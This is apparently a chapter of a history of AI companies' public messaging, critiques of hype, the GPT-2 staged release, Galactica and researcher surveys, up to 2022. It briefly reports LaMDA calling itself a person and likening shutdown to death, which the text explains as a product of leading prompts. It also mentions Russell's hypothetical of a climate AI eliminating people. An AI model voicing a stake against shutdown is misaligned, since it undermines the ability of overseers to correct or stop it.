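Anthropic's early investors included supporters of work on AI risk. Tallinn led the first round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whom Altman had proposed for OpenAI's governing board in 2015, also took part. Moskovitz was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave money to research on AI risk. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and that counted AI among the greatest threats to humanity.

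Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its directors could therefore put safety ahead of returns, but the public had little power to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If that is accurate, the company gave up the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT, though a young company might have had other reasons to wait. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made its founders' emails public. No lawsuit has done the same for Anthropic, so outsiders know much less about how its founders chose their public language.

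### Partnerships, principles and a protest

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study good practice and explain AI to the public. Eric Horvitz and Suleyman were its first co-chairs. Its board included company representatives and outsiders, among them a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union and, from January 2017, Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. The Partnership said it did not intend to lobby governments.

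In a January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark appears in a full copy of the email but not in the copy that OpenAI published. Brockman was guessing at a competitor's motives, and he was at the same time recommending the Partnership's head for OpenAI's board because she would bring "outside credibility". The digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, saying that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes.

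Google adopted its own AI principles in response to staff protests. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Leaked emails showed that Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, had urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the contract. She warned that journalists would seize on the idea of weaponised AI.

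In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. He listed seven aims, including safety and the avoidance of unfair bias, and four kinds of work that Google would refuse. These included weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas.

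Attitudes clearly changed Google's conduct in this case, since it gave up a contract and published its principles within days. But these were mostly the attitudes of its own employees, who were hard to replace, and they were objecting to a military use of existing technology, not to AGI.

Many other organisations published principles too. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide in 2019. Most had appeared since 2016, and companies had written more than a fifth of them. Transparency was the most common theme, but no principle appeared in all 84. With so many codes available, publishing one no longer did much to set a careful company apart.

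### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accused companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or setting up ethics bodies to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing how they behave. As a member of the European Union's expert group on AI, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had tried to define uses that Europe should never allow. In April 2019 he complained that the group had weakened these "red lines", and said that industry was promoting ethical debate to delay effective laws. Later that year Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, argued in *The Intercept* that technology companies had encouraged academic work on "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits.

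Google strengthened the critics' case that spring when it announced an outside council to advise it on its principles, then dissolved it just over a week later after employees objected to one of the members. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

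The companies replied that their principles had practical effects and that they welcomed laws. Google said in December 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had asked Congress that summer to regulate the same technology, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in January 2020 that he had no doubt AI needed regulation. These statements are evidence against the claim that companies opposed all rules, but not against the more careful charge that they wanted to shape the rules and keep them mild.

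Whether a promise was ethics washing depends largely on what the company had to give up to keep it and who could enforce it. Google gave something up by leaving Maven, but outsiders could not enforce its principles. DeepMind's agreement was legally binding, according to Hodson's source, but it was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were keeping it. OpenAI's Charter was public and could have required OpenAI to give up a great deal, but its most demanding promise would apply only if OpenAI decided that it did.

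### Conviction, recruitment or reassurance

The simplest explanation for this careful language is that the founders believed it. Legg named AI as his greatest fear for the century three years before Musk and Hawking made such fears famous. In February 2015, before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk told him privately that if he really believed AI was such a threat, "action should follow belief".

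The founders could sincerely hold these beliefs and still want power, money or a victory over Google. They feared AGI partly because someone else might control it, which let them justify competing as a safety measure. Sincere belief also doesn't explain why they stated the danger so much more strongly in private than in the announcement. They may have held back because many of the researchers they wanted to hire thought such talk absurd, but they don't give that reason in any of their published emails.

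Recruitment is the best-documented purpose of this self-presentation, at least for OpenAI. Musk said it was the whole point of the press release, Sutskever gave it as a reason for openness, and Brockman treated moral standing as a tool. The emails show that they used their principles to recruit. They don't establish that the principles were invented or that the recruits feared superintelligence. Researchers might have come for the freedom to publish, for the colleagues, or because they preferred a non-profit to Google.

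The evidence about donors points more directly to people who worried about AGI risk. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. That September, Altman reported that Karnofsky disliked the move towards a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. This account is third-hand, from notes by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis on a conversation with Altman. Musk, the largest donor, said the same month that he would stop paying unless the others committed to the non-profit. OpenAI stayed a non-profit for another year and a half. Anthropic's list of investors suggests something similar, but it does not show whether the founders adjusted their message to attract such people or simply agreed with them.

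The idea that the companies wanted to prevent regulation fits Google in 2018 much better than OpenAI in 2015. Altman told Musk that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". He also planned an open letter in favour of regulation, and suggested publishing it once the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He is unlikely to have written this to a friend if he was trying to keep governments away. By 2018, however, Brockman wanted influence over policy, and he saw distrust of other companies as an opportunity for OpenAI.

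It is harder to show that the general public's attitudes caused any of this. Hodson's report that DeepMind feared alarming people is direct evidence, but it rests on unnamed sources. Musk wanted the public's support in 2015, though he did not refer to any poll. Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which found low trust in technology companies, took place two months after OpenAI published its Charter. The companies' leaders could have sensed the distrust without reading a survey, but that is an inference from timing and common sense. Musk probably also influenced public attitudes himself, because he had helped spread fear of AI before he co-founded a company that promised to build it safely.

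## Accusations of hype, 2017 to 2022

OpenAI's founders worried in private about how their announcements would sound. From 2017, a number of researchers, most of whom built or studied AI for a living, complained in public that the whole field, including universities, was overselling its work. Their complaints about products already on sale have mostly held up, but later systems contradicted several of their claims about what the methods of the day could ever achieve.

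### Why predictions go wrong

Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", published by *MIT Technology Review* on 6 October 2017, he blamed careless extrapolation and limited imagination for much of what people wrote about AI. He criticized a forecast that robots would soon take over most groundskeeping and maintenance jobs. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes his reply that no robots were doing such work and nobody had realistically demonstrated one. He thought mistaken predictions made people afraid of things that would not happen, such as mass unemployment, the singularity, and an AI with alien values that tries to destroy humanity.

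Brooks argued that people misjudge machines because they are used to judging each other. Someone who describes a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that it is not edible, but a program can produce the same caption without this knowledge.

In 2017, Rodney Brooks also warned against assuming that exponential growth will continue. The largest iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007, so its capacity had nearly doubled every year. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year held 256, because customers had no use for more. The example shows that a trend can stop, but not how to predict when. The computing power that companies used to train their largest AI models kept growing steeply for years after he wrote.

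Brooks objected to talk of superintelligence because a technology far enough beyond anything in existence might as well be magic. People can claim any power for it, and nobody can refute them. He also expected people to meet many less capable machines first and adapt to them. The first point is fair against vague predictions, but it has less force against Stuart Russell's argument, which starts from a stated flaw in how engineers give machines their objectives. The second assumes that progress would be gradual, which believers in an intelligence explosion denied.

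Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes Rodney Brooks's claim that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people imagine. This was sound for robots, which somebody has to build, sell and install, but it failed for software that anyone could open in a browser. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release.

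Unlike many critics of other people's forecasts, Brooks published his own list of dated predictions, on 1 January 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

### Papers, investors and headlines

Some of the exaggeration began in research papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford accused their colleagues of presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which part of a new method made it work, adding needless mathematics, and misusing language. They took several of the bad examples from their own papers.

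Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about language bears most directly on hype. Researchers had used the name "reading comprehension" for answering questions about particular sets of texts. On one well-known set, a program could answer 73% of the questions by looking at a single sentence. A paper with accurate numbers could therefore easily lead to a headline that computers now read as well as people. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to the phrase "dermatologist-level" for skin-cancer detection, because the program had matched doctors on a fixed collection of pictures, while a dermatologist has to deal with whatever cases patients bring in.

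They held warnings about AI to the same standard. They pointed out that an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relating intelligence to "optimization power" assumes each can be measured by a single number. Steinhardt had himself contributed to safety research, co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others.

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the press and investors rewarded these habits. In Lipton's experience, news coverage of a start-up's research sometimes attracted investors, which gave researchers a financial reason to seek it. They admitted that they were speculating about causes, and they did not count how many papers had the faults they described. Readers of their drafts had objected that a fast and messy literature might advance knowledge more quickly than a careful one. For example, the 2012 paper that set off the deep-learning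 boom had combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that most of the checks they wanted would take only a few extra days.

The best evidence on the press comes from Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, more than from any other group. Roughly one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about ethics and discrimination.

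These figures show who set the agenda, but not how often the coverage was wrong. An article about a new product can still be critical, and one that quotes only the company's engineers can still be accurate. The stronger finding, that outlets often repeated self-interested claims about AI's value, depends on the researchers' reading of the articles. That finding is consistent with the optimistic tone that Fast and Horvitz found in the *New York Times*.

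Journalists could also exaggerate a danger without prompting from a company. In June 2017, Facebook researchers described programs that had learned to bargain with each other and drifted into repetitive, broken English. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people. The following month, several news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked.

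### What companies were selling

In November 2019 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, about products that could not work. He began with companies that claimed to judge job applicants' personalities from their body language and speech patterns in 30 seconds of video. He called one such product "an elaborate random number generator". Companies selling such assessments had together raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

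His explanation was that "AI" had become a label for unrelated technologies. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a real achievement that most experts would have thought impossible ten years earlier. It had nothing in common with software for predicting who would be a good employee, but the seller of that software could benefit from AlphaGo's prestige by calling it AI too.

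Narayanan thought AI was making rapid progress in perception, such as recognising faces or turning speech into text, because these tasks have right answers and plenty of examples. He thought it was improving at tasks that call for judgement, such as detecting spam or hate speech, but would never be perfect because reasonable people disagree about the answers. He saw no real progress in predicting what would happen to particular people, such as whether they would commit a crime or do well in a job.

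His main evidence was a competition in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. Organisers gave them about 13,000 facts on each family, collected through interviews and home visits over many years. Many of the experts who organised the contest had high hopes, but the best entries did poorly and hardly beat a simple formula that used four of the facts. Results in criminal justice research were similar. COMPAS, a commercial tool that used 137 facts about a defendant, predicted re-arrest correctly 65% of the time, while a formula that used only age and number of previous offences was correct 67% of the time.

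Narayanan claimed that AI was "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features" at predicting social outcomes, and he promised to change his mind if contrary evidence appeared. Some did in December 2023, when a team using Danish records on six million people reported that its program, life2vec, predicted early death better than simpler methods. However, death was not one of the outcomes he had listed. Chatbots did little to weaken his claim because they did not supply the information about people's lives that these predictions lacked.

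He was less careful about public opinion. Citing the 2018 poll by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, he told his audience that Americans believed the automation of all jobs was only ten years away, and he blamed advertising and credulous journalists. Zhang and Dafoe had asked about *almost* all economically relevant tasks, and they did not test where people got their ideas. He also said that AI already matched or beat people at diagnosing illness from scans, the sort of claim Lipton and Steinhardt had criticised the year before.

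The talk reached far more people than most academic work. *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* reports that people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and that Narayanan received 40 to 50 invitations within two days to turn them into an article or book. He and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student, later checked papers reporting that AI predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Every paper that claimed this contained errors, and after they corrected these, the AI methods did no better than 20-year-old ones.

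Driverless cars were the most expensive broken promise of the period. Mitchell (2021) collected the forecasts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, including a 2015 headline that readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020 and Musk's promise in 2019 of more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None of them came true, but the cars were late rather than impossible. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and later extended it to several large cities.

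### What deep learning could never do

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the most detailed case that deep learning, the field's favourite method, was nearing its limits. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses, most of them under headings with the words "thus far". Deep-learning programs needed huge numbers of examples, could not explain their answers and were easy to fool. A program that excelled at the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering programs from 75% to 36%.

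Marcus traced many of these failures to neural networks learning the patterns in their examples without learning the rule behind them. He had demonstrated this in 1997 with small networks, which he trained to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks repeated some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110). Every number in training had ended in 0, so they ended every answer in 0.

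Gary Marcus concluded in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) that deep learning would have to work alongside other techniques, especially programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, before anyone could build AGI. He also argued that it had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether someone can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. François Chollet of Google thought that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on vision and speech. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its inventors, was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure for adjusting a network's connections after each mistake. Developers nevertheless used back-propagation to train GPT-3 and its successors.

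Marcus's targets included Andrew Ng, who had written in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Ng had dismissed fears of killer robots, but Marcus thought he was raising hopes too high, and that disappointment, perhaps over driverless cars, could bring on another AI winter. Driverless cars did fall short of expectations, but no general AI winter followed.

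Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whose advisers had told her in 1990 to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications, tried to explain why experts kept making the same mistake. She argued that researchers treat each success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, had compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell argued that researchers also assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines and that intelligence does not need a body, and that they describe programs with words like "learn" and "understand", which overstate what the programs do.

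Mitchell used the last point against Bostrom and Russell. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate controller that restores the atmosphere by eliminating people. Mitchell objected that this scenario assumes a machine could be brilliant yet lack basic common sense. She wrote that human intelligence seems closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that it was "not at all clear" that these could be separated.

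Mitchell's evidence came from human minds, so it could not settle what a machine of a different design might do. Her objection also leaves out part of the argument, which is that a machine might understand perfectly well that people don't want to die and still pursue its objective. Later language models picked up a great deal of common sense without bodies, which counts against Mitchell's view of intelligence. But they could also explain why killing everyone would be a bad climate policy, so a machine that simply fails to grasp this now seems less likely.

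In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of them and that person asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

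The following March, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues turned to the harm such programs could do. The paper, which was at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google, describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". It acknowledges that larger models had pushed back "the boundaries of the possible", but objects that training them used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly document such huge collections of text, and that the collections over-represented some people. OpenAI, for example, had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links posted on Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. Bender and colleagues also warned that readers would see a mind behind fluent text, a danger that does not depend on the program being intelligent.

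The table sets the critics' claims about the limits of the method beside what happened later.

| Claim | Later systems |
|---|---|
| Deep learning cannot pick up a concept from a definition (Marcus) | Contradicted in 2020, when GPT-3 used invented words sensibly after reading one-sentence definitions |
| It has little to offer on common-sense questions (Marcus) | Contradicted by ChatGPT and GPT-4, which answered most such questions easily |
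| Small changes to the input can fool it (Marcus, Mitchell) | Still true, though later models coped with many changes that had defeated earlier ones |
| AGI needs other techniques as well (Marcus) | Disputed: developers gave later models calculators, search engines and proof checkers, but neural networks still did most of the work |
| Intelligence may need a body (Mitchell) | Contradicted for much intellectual work, while robots progressed more slowly |
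| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | Models gave good advice about bears and sticks, but philosophers still disagree about whether this is understanding |

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It turned an invented opening about unicorns living in the Andes into a fluent news story with quotations from a scientist. OpenAI disclosed that the sample took ten tries.

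OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training text and the training code because, it said, people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted its Charter, where it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

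Several journalists had tried the program before the announcement, and their stories appeared the same day. Headlines soon appeared about an AI too dangerous to release, although the announcement was more tentative. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Yann LeCun asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might spread fake news. Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

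The critics had a good argument. GPT-2 was a larger version of a known kind of program, and because OpenAI withheld it, the public had to take the company's word for its power and risks. The secrecy also attracted attention, though nobody has published evidence that OpenAI withheld the model for that reason.

OpenAI's staff defended the GPT-2 decision by arguing that someone would eventually build a model that ought not to be public, and that researchers would then need habits and rules for deciding what to release. They thought it better to practise while mistakes would do little harm, so their defence did not require GPT-2 to be very dangerous. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, Brockman later called the decision a "canonical moment" for the company and said, "There's no undo button for open source." Although a company can release a withheld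 model later, it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took a more sympathetic view in 2023. It argued that outsiders had found the decision easy to judge because they had never built something whose limits they could not find. OpenAI's researchers may well have felt that they had, but the newsletter made this argument after ChatGPT, when their confidence looked much more reasonable. OpenAI's staff also tended to pass over the risk that the public, told that a fairly harmless program was dangerous, would pay less attention to the next warning.

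OpenAI released the rest of the model in steps. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories generated by three of the model's versions.

| Release, 2019 | Size (parameters) | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

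(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.)

The last step doubled the model's size but raised its credibility score by only 0.19, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. Outsiders had also caught up by August, when two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people on internet forums discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no sign that they had built tools to do so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's writing was right about 95% of the time, which the company thought was too low to rely on the program alone.

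The absence of misuse has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals, who could already write spam cheaply. The delay may have deterred some of them, although after August they could have used the Brown graduates' copy. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because monitoring forums finds only people who talk about their plans. The result made the headlines look overstated, but it was compatible with OpenAI's claim that it needed the practice.

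### GPT-3 and Altman's complaint

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers instead of publishing it, and from June it let selected customers send the model text over the internet and receive a continuation. OpenAI said it did this because it needed revenue, few small firms could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who misused the service.

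Restricting access to GPT-3 served both safety and sales. Brockman told Tech Brew that GPT-3 was OpenAI's first general-purpose system to be "immediately commercially valuable". A company might have restricted access because it sincerely feared misuse or only because it wanted to charge for its product, so the decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

Early users posted their best results online, including working web pages that GPT-3 had written from short descriptions. On 19 July Sam Altman tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes, but in the same tweet he wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse. In September *The Guardian* published an essay under a headline that credited it to a robot. The editors explained in a note underneath that GPT-3 had written eight versions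 and that they had combined the best parts.

Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis easily found silly mistakes. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and the program continued, "You are now dead." OpenAI had not given them access, so they had to ask someone who had it to run their tests. This was a serious drawback of OpenAI's policy, because it let the company choose who could check its claims. OpenAI ended its waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021.

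By then, both sides accepted some of the criticism. Brockman conceded that people "rightly point to" GPT-3's lack of any deep understanding of the world, but he disagreed with Marcus about whether continuing with the same approach would fix it.

### Criti-hype

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product's power but judges that power to be bad rather than good. For instance, a critic who warns that video interviews let employers see into applicants' minds is repeating the sales pitch. Narayanan instead argued that the companies selling these interviews had a product that did not work. Vinsel also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock to describe problems that it would be nice to have, as opposed to those people actually face.

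Vinsel was writing about many technologies, but others soon applied his term, "criti-hype", to fears of AGI. In a podcast with Vinsel, Vice said people talk about machines that fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips "when they're selling something". Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the term to an open letter about AI's dangers that newspapers repeated uncritically, and argued that the real dangers were surveillance and data theft.

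The term describes a real mistake, but applying it to a warning doesn't show that the warning is wrong. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. OpenAI benefited from the attention it gained in 2019 by warning that language models would help propagandists. The warning was premature about GPT-2, but it correctly anticipated the direction of later misuse. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, although none had gained much of an audience.

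Self-interest can also lead developers to understate the danger. Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate. Critics of hype accuse developers of exaggerating the danger, while Yampolskiy accuses them of hiding it. Both can point to a plausible financial motive, so motives cannot settle who is right. Some of the warnings also came from people with nothing to sell, such as Norbert Wiener.

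Vinsel's complaint about attention is harder to answer, because it could be justified even if the distant danger were real. Newspapers have limited space, and readers thinking about superintelligence may not be thinking about a faulty program that decides who gets bail. But critics who dismiss everything as hype can also miss what is happening. Blix and Glimmer are themselves hostile to the technology companies, yet their *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* calls that response "dangerously inadequate" at a time when AI is already affecting jobs and visas.

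### LaMDA and Galactica

On 11 June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine's job had been to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described itself as a person and compared being switched off to death.

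Lemoine had led LaMDA toward claiming to be sentient. Early in the conversation he told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. Google had trained LaMDA to continue conversations plausibly, and the plausible reply was yes. The writer Janelle Shane showed the weakness of such evidence by interviewing GPT-3 about what it was like to be a squirrel. GPT-3 answered that it spent its days running, jumping and eating nuts.

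Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found no evidence for them and a good deal against them. It put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July. Google was playing down its own product, which does not fit a simple theory that technology firms welcome any talk of their machines' powers. The company had its own reasons, since a sentient product would have created serious legal and ethical problems.

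Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, her former co-leader at Google, wrote in the *Post* that they had warned the company about this mistake. That summer, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that public discussion had "gone beyond parody" and that arguments over sentience distracted people from whether AI products worked. Many news reports also conflated sentience with AGI, though a machine might be able to do all of a scientist's work without feeling anything.

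Meta's language model Galactica failed because it produced convincing but false text. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and put a public demonstration online on 15 November 2022. The company advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Within hours people had prompted it to write an authoritative-sounding article about the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, called it dangerous after asking it about subjects he knew and finding that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded right.

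Meta warned on Galactica's website that the model could make things up, but advertised it for work in which made-up information does the most harm. The company took the demo down after three days, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Thirteen days after the takedown, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general chatbot that also invented facts and references, and described it as a research preview.

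## Researchers' opinions on the eve of ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

The researchers who argued in public over GPT-2 and LaMDA were a small part of their field, and people with moderate or undecided views had little reason to join in. Three surveys reached a wider group. In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had polled the American public in 2018, and several colleagues surveyed published machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022. In May and June of that year, a team based mainly at New York University polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The last responses arrived less than four months before ChatGPT was released.

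### Whom machine-learning authors trusted

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2019 survey, which ran from 16 September to 13 October. The team, which included Allan Dafoe, emailed 3,030 people, most of whom had published at the 2018 ICML or NeurIPS conference, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions. The team reused questions from the 2018 American poll to compare researchers with the public.

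Each respondent scored five randomly chosen organisations on how much they would trust each one to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape the development of advanced AI. The possible scores were 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal).

| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations, such as AAAI | 2.12 | 1.35 |
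| An international research body like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

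(The public scored its confidence in each organisation to develop or manage AI, so the columns are only roughly comparable. A dash means that there is no comparable figure. The researchers' score for the US military comes from those working in the United States.)

Respondents trusted scientific bodies most, which is not surprising, since AAAI consists of people much like them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the most trusted organisations played little part in building AI.

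OpenAI had the highest trust score of any company, but it was only halfway between "not too much" trust and "a fair amount". Roughly 100 to 130 people scored each company, giving a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so OpenAI's lead over Microsoft, DeepMind and Google may be due to chance. OpenAI and DeepMind had spent years presenting themselves as unusually careful, but researchers trusted them about as much as they trusted Microsoft. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company six months before the survey, but without an earlier score, it is unclear whether that reduced researchers' trust.

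The low scores for Chinese companies depend partly on who answered. Respondents with a first degree from the United States gave them an average score of 0.46, while those with a first degree from China gave them 1.29. The Chinese-educated group also trusted Western companies more than the American-educated group did (1.56 compared with 1.16).

The researchers surveyed rated the importance of 13 problems that AI might cause within ten years. They put bias in criminal justice first, followed closely by the safety of driverless cars and the failure of critical systems. They rated keeping AI "aligned with human values" lower, at 2.35 out of 3, while the public rated it 2.55. The two groups' similar ratings for critical failures are not directly comparable, because the researchers' question gave a power cut lasting several days as an example, while the public's described the death of a tenth of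 humanity.

### Safety, secrecy and weapons

Sixty-eight per cent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, compared with just under half in 2016. But Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of safety research. The 2016 examples included work on long-term existential risks. The 2019 version covered making systems more robust, easier to interpret and better at doing what their operators intend, which a researcher could support while dismissing the idea of superintelligence.

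OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 when the survey took place, and the answers gave some support to both sides of the dispute over that decision. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions should hold a serious ethical discussion before publishing work that might do harm. Zhang and colleagues specified that the discussion should last at least an hour and be able to stop publication. But 22% thought researchers must share a trained model every time, and another 31% thought they needed a very strong reason not to. About half the respondents therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who withheld a model, as OpenAI's critics had.

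Researchers' opposition to military work varied sharply by use. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed colleagues working on weapons that choose and fire at targets on their own, compared with 20% for surveillance for intelligence agencies and only 6% for military logistics. If their own employer decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, though far fewer might actually do so. Still, Google had given up Project Maven the year before after a protest by its staff, and 59% of respondents supported that decision while 9% opposed it.

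### Earlier bestsellers, same date for human-level AI

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues published the survey's forecasts in a separate paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, they got 2058.

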